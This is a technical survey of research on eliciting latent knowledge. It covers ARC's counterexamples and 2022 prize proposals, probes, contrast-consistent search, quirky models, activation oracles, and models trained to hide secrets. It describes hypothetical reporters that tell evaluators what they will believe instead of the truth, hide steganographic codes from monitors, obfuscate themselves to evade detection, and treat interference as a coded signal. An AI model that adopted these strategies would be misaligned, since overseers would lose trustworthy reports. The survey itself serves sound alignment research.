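The general translator loses its advantage over the simulator at 10¹² variables and the narrow one at 10¹⁴, so narrowing the question delays the problem without removing it. If the simulator needs 1,000 bits to reuse the predictor's own model of people, as in Christiano's earlier figures, the general translator loses its advantage at only a million variables. The real relationship between the two sizes is unknown. Christiano and colleagues admit that their physics example can't grow forever, because the physical world has finite complexity, but they expect other mismatches between world models to have a similar effect. They made the same point precisely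 with the Game of Life, where the cell patterns a translator must store can grow faster than people's rules about objects.

Running time may be a better guide. The human simulator has to draw inferences throughout people's world model to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look up results the predictor has already computed. Looking up results among 10¹³ variables could still be slow. But the simulator also needs more computation to draw better conclusions when the questions are hard. The translator can use the predictor's conclusions without repeating the work, and this advantage might grow as predictors improve.

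The advantage disappears if inference in people's world model is easy enough on the training scenarios, because the simulator's running time then stays fixed while the translator's keeps rising. Some hard inference problems wouldn't help to distinguish the reporters, because they would defeat the predictor too. For example, nobody can feasibly recover a well-encrypted message from the scrambled text.

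Developers would need scenarios that are hard for the simulator but that the predictor has already solved. Translation would also have to save more time than any other change to the simulator. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a clever dataset that meets both conditions, and they considered this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones. They would be content if the fastest reporter used direct translation as one of its tools, since developers might then extract that part.

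### Variables that the predictor computes late

The predictor computes what happens in the vault before it computes what the camera shows, so a reporter that relies on the finished footage is suspect. Developers could let the reporter choose which of the predictor's variables to read, and penalize it according to the total computation needed to produce them. They would also have to penalize the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read only the predictor's inputs and repeat the predictor's computation itself.

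Suppose, with invented times, that a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond at minute 5. At minute 40 the screen rips, and anyone watching can see what happened. The direct translator can answer "No, the diamond is gone" once the predictor has simulated five minutes. The human simulator's answer depends on whether people will notice, which requires simulating all 40 minutes, so the penalty favours the translator.

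Suppose a more careful robber tampers with the camera at minute 2 and will take the diamond at minute 5 only if nobody can detect it. At minute 2 the predictor hasn't yet determined whether the theft will happen, but it can already infer that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter could save time by stopping as soon as it finds an argument either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. Its answers would still match the training labels, because people's beliefs are correct in the training scenarios. With the careful robber, the reporter would answer that the diamond is safe even though the robber takes it.

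The penalty favours this shortcut even if it saves time only occasionally in training. Computing another variable takes longer in a larger predictor, so checking for a reason to stop becomes more worthwhile. A penalty meant to stop the reporter from using people's beliefs can therefore reward it for consulting them early.

### Reporters that work with many predictors

A translator depends on the details of the predictor it translates. To find out whether a diamond is present, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. If someone rearranged those variables, the check would give meaningless answers. The human simulator needs only the actions and the footage, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggested penalizing a reporter more heavily the more predictors it works with.

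Nobody can count all possible predictors, so their algorithm searches for the simplest one that suits the reporter. The penalty is roughly

L(actual predictor) − L(best alternative) + size of the reporter,

where L is a predictor's size plus a charge for implausible answers when the reporter is attached to it. If a much smaller predictor would do, the difference is large. A translator that works only with the actual predictor pays just for its own size. The details of a translation then do double duty, because they also reveal a lot about how the predictor works.

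In the invented example with 10¹⁴ variables, the general translator takes 10¹¹ bits to specify and the simulator takes 10⁹. If each variable takes at least one bit to describe, the predictor is at least 10¹⁴ bits. A simulator that also works with a predictor half as large gets an added penalty of at least 5 × 10¹³ bits, so the translator is preferred by a wide margin.

But a predictor can have many variables and a short description. A model of physics, for example, might apply the same few laws to every atom. If the whole predictor takes only 10¹⁰ bits to describe, the simulator's extra penalty is at most 10¹⁰ bits, so it still beats the translator. The simulator could also memorize the predictor for about the same penalty, spot-check it before answering, and give nonsense if anything has changed. A realistic predictor would be more complicated because it must also describe the starting arrangement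 of the world, including the people in it. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would make the penalty work, though they don't consider the question settled.

The simulator can defeat the formula above even more simply by measuring the predictor's size and answering nonsensically whenever the predictor is smaller than expected. No smaller replacement for the predictor then works, so the extra penalty vanishes even when the predictor is complicated.

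Some evidence suggests that good explanations are specific to one model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work in which models explained their own computations better than other models could. This fits the idea behind the penalty, but it doesn't show that the penalty would exclude a simulator designed to look specific.

### Inconsistent answers across scenarios

Evaluators could also compare a reporter's answers across many scenarios. Suppose two scenarios have almost the same actions and footage, but tampering is obvious in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that one, it may be reporting what people can detect.

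Christiano and colleagues give a subtler example. In some scenarios, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that everything looks fine. Some action sequences repeatedly access one location in memory. The predictor knows that this can corrupt the camera, so it raises its estimate of the chance of tampering to 49% for these sequences. People notice the memory access but don't understand it, so they leave their estimate at 1%.

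When those actions occur, the predictor expects the diamond to look safe about half the time. The human simulator takes this forecast and asks what people would conclude from each video. They would think tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations, and would rarely need both. Across all the forecast videos, the two reporters give these probabilities:

| | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both |
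|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | about 0.25% |
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | about 0.5% |

The human simulator's figures would imply a 6% chance of both events if the two were independent. Christiano and colleagues put its actual figure for both at 0.5%, but multiplying out their numbers gives 0.25%. The direct translator treats the events as independent, so its figure for both is 49% of 1%, or about 0.5%. A penalty for strange negative correlations like the simulator's would favour direct translation.

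The reporter has no information about which scenarios evaluators will compare, so false answers have to be consistent across a vast number of them. This resembles a result in complexity theory, in which a judge can check far more by questioning two powerful witnesses who can't communicate than by questioning one, because neither witness knows what the other has been asked. In the best case, answering honestly would be the easiest way to stay consistent.

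However, a bad reporter could start with the human simulator's answers, look for correlations that evaluators would find odd, and adjust its answers to remove them. To do this, it needs information about the direction of people's mistakes. Running the whole predictor might take a lot of computation, but a model only twice as large as people's could reveal many of the same mistakes. If the predictor is a trillion times larger than people's model, running the intermediate one adds almost no computation by comparison. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. They call their argument that cheating is also fast "very far from watertight".

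### Making honesty pay for its own complexity

Earlier in 2021, Christiano had tried to cancel the human simulator's advantage by changing the order in which training builds the model. In his earlier figures, translation takes 10,000 bits and predicting people's answers takes 1,000. The translator needs more bits partly because it repeats information about the meaning of language, which the model of people already contains because people use language. Christiano wanted to specify the translation first and then use it to work out part of the model of people.

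His network has two outputs, one that translates and one that predicts what people would say. Training proceeds as if it built the network in two stages:

1. It specifies both outputs and half of the trillion-bit world model, leaving out how people answer questions. This costs half a trillion bits plus 11,000.
2. It fills in the other half, but accepts only versions in which the two outputs agree on questions that people have answered correctly.

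If only one in 2^10,000 possible models of people would use language correctly, requiring agreement saves 10,000 bits. The second stage then takes half a trillion bits minus 10,000. The total is a trillion bits plus 1,000, the same as for the human simulator. This is at best a tie, which Christiano hoped to break with the more careful labelling process described earlier.

Hubinger (2021), in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, worked through the idea with Christiano and found many ways to defeat it. Several work because any model can impose a condition on the second stage, and only stating the condition adds to the model's complexity, while everything that follows from it adds nothing. A dishonest model could require its world model to be logically consistent. Worse, it could require one part of every training input to be predictable from the rest. That might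 determine most of the world model, including how people use language, and remove the honest model's advantage in simplicity.

Hubinger tried to close this loophole by requiring agreement on all possible inputs, rather than on the training data. But people would answer some of those questions wrongly, so the two outputs should agree only where people can understand the question. Training can satisfy this requirement by producing a model of people who understand nothing. Hubinger called this the "rocks for brains" problem and thought it basically fatal to the revised method. In a milder variant, the modelled people avoid situations that would make their behaviour complicated to describe, such as living for a million years.

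One possible fix is to require agreement only on basic facts, if someone can define "basic" without using a model of people. Hubinger thought that defining it this way might not be very difficult. In the original version, dividing the world model between the two stages may also require too many bits, and this problem is unresolved.

Christiano and colleagues later proposed using a similar trick to shorten the translation itself. Suppose the predictor represents the world as quarks. Instead of listing which arrangements of quarks are diamonds, a reporter could state only that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the earth's mantle, then search for a definition that fits. A few such facts may be enough to identify diamonds, while a human simulator has to include everything people believe about them. But the search must exclude the human simulator from the possible definitions,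 and nobody has shown how to do that.

### The 2022 prize

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *ELK prize results* reports on a public contest for solutions to this problem. ARC received 197 proposals in January and February 2022. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win by overcoming every counterexample ARC had listed so far, so a prize didn't mean that ARC thought the method would work. ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

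#### Making the answers informative

Since the human simulator gives the same answers whenever the footage is the same, some entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. But a bad reporter can use that state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that people would find compatible with the footage, so its answers vary without revealing what happened.

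The largest group of prize-winning proposals required the reporter's answers to be useful to another AI system. Typically, a second model would try to reconstruct the predictor's activations from those answers, and training would reward the reporter if the reconstruction succeeded. A randomly chosen story should be much harder to use for this than a true one.

The reporter could cheat by hiding a code in its wording, a technique called steganography. Entrants responded by restricting reporters to short answers and checking that the answers were consistent with each other. In ARC's harder counterexample, the reporter hides the code in its answers about facts that the footage doesn't settle, such as, in an extreme case, what is happening on the far side of the moon. Developers can avoid irrelevant questions like that, but the footage also doesn't settle whether anyone has tampered with the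 camera. That is the owner's most important question, and a reporter might use its answer to transmit something else.

#### Hiding the human simulator

Other entrants looked for the human simulator inside the reporter. A reporter that simulates people should contain parts that help predict their behaviour. Developers could train a second model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations, and penalize the reporter if the second model did well.

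ARC's counterexample is a deliberately obfuscated human simulator. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can feasibly reuse its parts. Many cryptographers think very strong forms of this are possible, and weaker ones would defeat the proposals ARC received. Obfuscation makes the simulator larger and slower, but if simulation originally took much less computation than translation, the obfuscated simulator still takes less and passes the test. Obfuscation also defeats a penalty on reporters for being easy to adapt to many predictors.

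This could happen simply because an obfuscated simulator had the lowest total penalty, without any intent to hide anything. The counterexample doesn't establish whether gradient descent could find such a program.

#### Restricting what the reporter reads

Several prize-winning proposals limited how many of the predictor's activations a reporter could use. If the reporter chooses activations as it goes, it can stop once it has enough to predict what people will believe, as with the careful robber. If developers choose a fixed set in advance, the set may not contain the information an honest reporter needs. For example, a predictor might list facts in the order it inferred them, so nobody could tell beforehand where in the list the diamond would appear. Choosing activations at random doesn't help if the human simulator needs fewer of them than the direct translator.

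Another proposal was to use the reporter to alter the predictor's beliefs. Developers would find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter say the diamond is gone, rerun the later computation, and check whether the reporter's other answers change sensibly. But a bad reporter can monitor one small part of the predictor for signs of interference, treat any it finds as a coded instruction, and describe what people would expect if the diamond were gone. Altering that small part is then easier than altering the predictor's beliefs about the diamond, so the search finds that change instead.

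#### Keeping the reporter honest through small changes

Sam Marks won a prize for proposing to penalize reporters whose answers change abruptly when the situation barely changes. In a series of thefts, for example, a robber might put up a fake screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until by the tenth theft the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The theft has hardly changed, but the human simulator suddenly stops reporting it. It is hard, however, to define a small change in the predictor's terms. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, inserting the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and an honest reporter's answer should then change abruptly.

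A related group of proposals involved training reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors. The first predictor might be simple enough for training to favor direct translation, and each later reporter would need only a small adjustment. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system that starts honest will stay honest. ARC replied that a predictor can acquire a second way of predicting the world while still mostly using the first. An honest reporter would need a whole new translation for the second method, even if that method mattered little at first. Adding a human simulator for the second method could be a smaller change, and the resulting reporter would then be honest only when the predictor used the first.

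The table gives some of the other ideas.

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Compress the predictor's state, keeping enough to answer questions but not to reconstruct the footage | The compressed state stores what a human simulator would conclude |
| Let the predictor save work by handing problems, described in human terms, to a model that reasons as people do | The predictor describes an imaginary computer running whatever calculation it wants done |
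| Hide parts of the input at random | A modified simulator guesses what people would say given the missing parts |
| Train in simulated worlds where the right answers are known | Honesty may not carry over to the real world, and realistic simulations are very hard to build |
| Train many reporters and keep those that agree | If simulators are easier to learn, they may agree with each other |
| Learn from increasingly careful evaluators and extrapolate | The reporter imitates an even more careful evaluator, who still misses some tampering |

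Harris and colleagues tested training with labelled evaluators, which is close to the last of these. Labelling the evaluators prevents the reporter from imitating one better evaluator throughout, since it has to reproduce each one's mistakes. But ARC expects the reporter to learn how the labels arose, and then behave badly when given a label that no real evaluation could have produced.

### ARC's preferred combinations and the nearest experiments

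In 2021 Christiano and colleagues saw most promise in the penalties based on computation, especially when combined with consistency checks. They also liked the penalty for fitting many predictors when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor. They were most excited about a vaguer approach, examining why a reporter's answers are consistent.

For example, people expect a diamond in the room at minute 10 to still be there at minute 11. A direct translator might satisfy this expectation because the predictor has one neuron for each of these facts and a strong connection between the two. A human simulator satisfies it because it searches for a story people will find consistent. If developers could trace such reasons, they could prefer reporters whose consistency comes from the predictor. They would first need a precise account of what a reason is, which Christiano and colleagues didn't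 have.

The owner of a powerful AI system who has little time to prepare could train many reporters with different data and combinations of penalties, and reject any plan if even one reports tampering. This method needs only one reporter to flag each problem. It fails if training encourages some reporters to raise alarms whether or not there is tampering, because the owner would then reject every plan.

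They also expected these methods to fail for large predictors that do their own learning. Such a predictor might train a smaller model inside itself to forecast how certain objects behave, and that inner model would have latent knowledge too. The reporter would have to solve ELK again to extract that knowledge, even though it could score just as well by imitating people's answers.

The closest experiments on real models test parts of these ideas, but not the penalties. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and make systematic mistakes when it mentioned Bob. For example, Bob's answer counted a sum as right if its first digit was one too high. The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking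 the correct answer, while those on later layers were less predictable.

They therefore proposed using the earliest layer whose probe achieves at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over chance. This resembles penalizing variables that the predictor computes late. However, the rule was for choosing among finished probes, and the models had learned Bob's mistakes in a brief extra round of training. If a predictor computed what people would believe before it computed the truth, choosing an early layer could make the probe more likely to report those beliefs instead of the truth.

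The same experiments give weaker support to consistency. On Bob's hardest questions, the best probe trained with labels on Alice's easy ones recovered 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful answers. CCS, which looks for opposite scores on a claim and its denial, recovered 54%. When Mallen and colleagues trained CCS on all the examples without labels, as its designers intended, it recovered only 15%, even though they used correct answers to decide which end of its scale meant "true". ARC's consistency checks would compare many scenarios and could be much more demanding.

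The prize's most popular idea now has a counterpart in frontier models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Both copies were first trained on summaries written by Claude, after which the rebuilt activations captured 30–40% of the variation in the originals. Further training raised this to 60–80%.

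To check for hidden codes, the researchers then paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse. In some early runs without the practice on summaries, however, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough training would probably lead to steganography. The garbled descriptions are a mild form of the prize counterexample, and the practice on summaries seems to have done more than the reward to prevent them.

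The descriptions avoided hidden codes but still made false claims about the model's input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly the same throughout training. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify false claims reliably. Being useful to a second model therefore favours the truth only weakly. These systems also describe whatever an activation contains, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if training also rewarded answers that evaluators find convincing.

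### How much an imagined failure should count

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* contrasts ARC's worst-case standard with probabilistic reasoning, but still takes the human simulator seriously. It says experiments have already shown systems gaming their feedback in some cases, and that the worry about highly capable systems would remain even without that evidence.

One critic of the prize counterexamples objected that researchers must at some point say what kind of AI system they are defending against, because otherwise someone can always dismiss a solution by changing the system. Another reader of the 2021 report asked how likely each penalty was to help, particularly where the previous ones had failed. The respondent conceded that ARC's method isn't well suited to answering this. The answer is probably the most useful thing to know when choosing penalties to combine, because two weak penalties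 with unrelated failures could help more together than two stronger ones that fail on the same predictor.

Most of the counterexamples assume that simulating people is much simpler and faster than translating from the predictor, so a bad reporter can add memorized checks, obfuscation or a consistent false story and still be simpler and faster than an honest one. If translation is simple and fast, even the plain complexity penalty may be enough. In Mallen and colleagues' experiments, a probe with at most a few thousand parameters could often extract the right answer from models with billions, which suggests that translation was simple for those questions. But people already understood the questions, and the models had learned about them largely from human writing. Measuring how the complexity and running time of translation grow as models improve, and as their knowledge moves further from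 ours, would do more to settle the dispute than designing another reporter.

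## Reading the answer from the model's internal activations

Probes, the small classifiers that scored statements in some of the earlier experiments, are the simplest kind of reporter researchers have tried. A probe usually has one weight for each number it reads, so it is too small to reason about the world or simulate an evaluator. If it gives right answers while the model's own answers are wrong, the model has probably already computed something close to the right answers. But a large model may itself compute what people would believe, because this helps it predict what they write, and a probe could pick that up instead of the truth.

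### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. In most current language models, each layer recomputes every token's activations from the previous layer's activations for that token and the tokens before it. Therefore, only the activations for the last word of "The earth is round" can reflect the whole sentence.

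Fitting a probe takes four steps:

1. Researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false.
2. They run each statement through the model and record the activations φ at its last token, in one chosen layer.
3. They fit weights θ and a constant b so that p = σ(θ · φ + b) is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
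4. They keep the weights fixed and apply the probe to statements on which they don't trust the model's own answer.

The last step works only if the probe detects truth, rather than something that happened to accompany it in the training statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this by rebuilding an earlier method that used statements about subjects such as animals, chemical elements and inventions. Their probes were small neural networks that read the activations of Meta's LLaMA model. On a subject left out of their training set, the probes were right between 69% and 97% of the time, so they appeared to detect truth in general.

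Levinstein and Herrmann then added negations, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes' accuracy on scientific facts fell from over 80% to about 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing. When they added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, the new probes' accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. The first probes may have measured whether the words in a sentence belong together, as "earth", "orbits" and "sun" do, which matches truth well only in sentences without negation.

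### Contrast-consistent search

More varied labels might fix the problem with negation, but evaluators can't supply labels for latent facts. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the logical requirement that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to one.

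For each yes-or-no question, CCS uses two texts, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". It records the activations for both and subtracts the average for each kind of text, to remove the effect of the last word. Training looks for the probe with the lowest average value of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't sum to one. A probe could satisfy it by always giving both answers 0.5, so the second term penalizes a lack of confidence. Suppose the question is "Are cats mammals?" and the probe gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.2. The first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. A probe that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25.

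To answer the question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives 0.85 here, so the answer is "yes". The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues used correct answers to choose, as Canavan and colleagues did later.

They tested CCS on six models and ten sets of questions. It was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. These averages leave out one model that had been trained on most of the questions. They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. They had hoped for this result, but it is weak evidence because most of the other models weren't misled.

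### Other features with the same consistency

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss isn't specific to truth. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, written as 1 or 0. Take a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is [h − h]² = 0, and the second is min{h, 1 − h}² = 0. The probe therefore has zero loss, even though its answers depend only on h.

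A probe that reports people's beliefs can also have a very low CCS loss. In the camera exploit, an evaluator who has seen the footage is at least 99.9% sure that the diamond is in the room, and so at most 0.1% sure that it isn't. A probe that reports these beliefs has a loss of no more than 0.000001. The predictor gives only a 5% chance that the diamond is in the room, and a probe that reports this has a loss of 0.0025. The mistaken evaluator's beliefs get a slightly lower loss because the second term rewards confidence.

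The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such property, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, in which the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive. When they added "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt, the accuracy of CCS and two other unsupervised methods fell to about 50%. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, had learned to distinguish perfectly between prompts ending in "Banana" and prompts ending in "Shed".

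In a more realistic version, each prompt said that Alice was an expert on film reviews and gave her opinion, chosen at random. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In a third experiment, the prompt gave no opinion about the final text and only showed that Alice, who dislikes capitalism, always names the wrong topic when a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given about companies and the right answer about everything else. The other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate.

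Farquhar and colleagues admit that these probes may not track a simulated person's beliefs. In the second experiment, for example, a probe could have checked whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt. They still expect capable models to represent what others believe, since this helps predict text by different political groups, cultures and famous people. Any such set of beliefs will be roughly consistent, so adding more rules of logic to the loss may not rule it out. Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has found truth.

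Burns had hoped that a model would contain only a few features that resemble truth, so that researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be too many for this to work. Even two candidates could be hard to tell apart. Researchers might look for the one that stays confident on questions people can't answer, because a simulated person should be unsure there. This test would work for an unsolved problem in mathematics, but not for the camera exploit, where people are confident and wrong.

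CCS also gave much the same answers as PCA, which ignores logical consistency. CCS may therefore have succeeded mostly because it compares pairs of statements, rather than because of its loss. Canavan and colleagues' three challenges later exposed similar weaknesses in other unsupervised probes. However, an ordinary probe trained with correct labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments.

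### Probes on models that err for Bob

Mallen and colleagues tested labelled probes where a model's own answers are wrong, using quirky models that answer correctly for Alice and make mistakes for Bob. They fine-tuned eight open models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 96 quirky models. Bob's rules produce mistakes like those a careless person might make, which are harder to separate from the truth than random errors would be.

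Mallen and colleagues measured their probes by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, a probe can have a high AUROC even if nobody knows what cutoff score should separate true from false.

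As in the weak-to-strong experiments, they then calculated what share of the gap between a floor and a ceiling each probe recovered, using AUROC instead of accuracy. The ceiling comes from a probe trained on Alice's correct answers to her own prompts, and the floor from one trained on Bob's answers to his. Both probes read the last layer. On the hardest quarter of the questions, the ceiling averaged 0.87 and the floor averaged 0.53.

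The best of seven kinds of probe was a linear classifier that read the activations for both possible answers. When Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's prompts and tested it on Bob's, it recovered 89% of the gap. When they trained it on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hardest ones, it recovered 75%, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.79. The table shows the results of this harder test for each task.

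| Question | Bob's rule for answering "yes" | Share of the gap recovered on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | It lies east of Greenwich | 92% |
| Is this review positive? | It contains a word from a list of positive words | 92% |
| Is this sum right? | The first digit is one too high | 81% |
| Is this the answer to the science question? | It appears in the accompanying text | 40% |

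Even the last layer still contained the right answers when the models gave wrong ones. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts had an AUROC of 0.862, against 0.867 on Alice's. So the fine-tuning had changed the models' outputs without removing much of their knowledge. Probes also recovered more of the gap in more capable models.

The fine-tuning method made some difference. Most of these models had learned Bob's rules through LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that changes a network in only a few ways. When Mallen and colleagues adjusted all the weights instead, the best probe's share on hard questions fell from 76% to 69%, averaged over all but the largest model. A system trained throughout to satisfy mistaken evaluators might be harder to read than either.

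Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untruthful answers without working out the right ones. They put a probe on every layer and recorded the list of scores x for each of Alice's easy questions. The average μ and covariance Σ of these lists describe normal behaviour, and

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

measures how far a new case lies from normal, relative to the usual spread. The best versions told Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95, without having seen any of Bob's. But every untruthful answer came with Bob's name in the prompt, so the detector may have responded partly to the name. Anyone using it would also have to choose a threshold for raising the alarm, and honest answers to hard questions may look unusual next to honest answers to easy ones.

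### Activation oracles

A probe answers only the question on which researchers trained it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer many kinds of question about activations in ordinary language. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model whose activations it reads. It works as follows:

1. Researchers run the original model on some text and record its activations from one layer.
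2. They write a prompt for the oracle that contains a question, such as "Is this statement true?", and one placeholder token for each recorded activation.
3. After the oracle's second layer, they add each recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder: h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖. The scaling makes the added vector as long as the one already there.
4. The oracle finishes processing the prompt and writes an answer.

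The training data consisted of about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle answered questions about instructions given to the original model, such as what tone to adopt. In the second, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, including whether a statement was true. In the third, it predicted up to 20 tokens just before or after the passage the activations came from. The third kind needs no human labels, so developers can make as many of these examples as they like, and adding them improved results on most tests.

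Such oracles might only reconstruct the input text and answer from that. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people. They recorded activations while a model read only "My name is" and one of the names, then asked the oracle for facts such as that person's favourite food. For open models, the oracles were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for copies without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle was right 35% of the time. These scores are low, but the answers weren't in the input text, so the oracles must have got some information from what the model had learned.

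The oracles often guess wrong, and their training doesn't teach them to express doubt. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate how much to trust an oracle's answer. The best was to list the possible answers and have the oracle score each one. This helps an auditor who is looking for one of twenty words, but the vault's owner can't list a camera exploit that nobody has imagined. Nor does an oracle's failure to mention something show that the activation doesn't represent it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between what an activation represents and what an oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

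Several successors appeared in 2026. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders learn from reconstruction instead of from questions and answers. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) describes a hybrid that trains first on question answering, then on turning an activation into text and back. Oracle Lens, which *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses as a comparison, produces short phrases and can convert them back into directions in the activations. *Split Personality Training* instead trains a second persona inside the model itself, so that the persona can use the model's internal states directly.

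*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares an autoencoder's descriptions with the answers of an oracle given one general request. Monitors that read the oracle's answers were somewhat worse at picking out the true account of what the model was doing. The two kinds of text shared only a minority of their concepts, which is a little worrying because both described the same activations. Some of the autoencoder's explanations also reflected the describing model's own processing rather than that of the model under study. A reporter that relies on its own processing in this way won't help when only the predictor has the answer.

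### Models with planted secrets

According to the same paper, a monitor that reads activations can do better than one that reads the transcript only if the activations contain something that the input doesn't. A secret that a model learned in fine-tuning meets this condition. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information and deny having it:

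- The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- The hidden-instruction model receives an ordinary request together with an encoded instruction, such as to reply in Polish. It follows the instruction without revealing it.
- The user-gender model gives advice that suits a man or a woman, but denies knowing which the user is.

The researchers used a smaller language model as the auditor. They told it what kind of secret to look for, gave it one conversation and the output of one elicitation method, and asked it to name the secret. Some methods used only the audited model's text. In a prefill attack, the researchers write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Other methods used the model's activations. The logit lens turns a middle layer's activations into the words the model would predict from them, and a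 sparse autoencoder breaks activations into features that people can try to label.

When users asked the models directly for their secrets, prefill attacks let the auditor identify the hidden instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, but almost nothing worked on the Taboo model. Reading activations usually helped, but less than prefilling did. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to reveal a secret without using it, so the secret may not appear in the activations then. Activations were more useful in ordinary conversations, where the model needed the secret to answer well. The same kind of information from models without a secret mostly didn't help the auditor, so the improvement came from what fine-tuning had added.

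Karvonen and colleagues tried their oracles on these models without retraining them. The oracles found the Taboo word only 21% of the time, though the best earlier method that read activations found it just 4% of the time. For hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles also did at least as well as the best text-only methods on two of the three kinds of secret. They were much simpler to use than the earlier methods because each test took only one question.

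Planted secrets can mislead researchers, as an early draft of Cywiński and colleagues' study shows. The researchers had trained the draft's Taboo and user-gender models only on conversations related to their secrets, which left traces of the secrets throughout the models' activations. Methods that read activations looked unrealistically good on the Taboo model. Their advantage shrank after the researchers added at least ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

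### Models that censor what they know

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied existing censored models instead of planting a secret in one. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misreport politically sensitive topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly anyway, so they must know at least some of the facts. The researchers wrote 90 test questions on twelve such topics with the help of an uncensored model, and used another to collect over 1,500 facts that good answers might mention. They tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

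The smaller model revealed the most when it was fine-tuned on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics. Over ten answers to each question, the share of facts it revealed rose from 26% to 73%. Since the training examples contained none of these facts, the model must have known them already. Two text-only methods also worked well: showing the model 16 truthful answers to other questions, and having it continue a document in which an "unbiased AI" is about to reply. Both also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, though no method removed every false answer.

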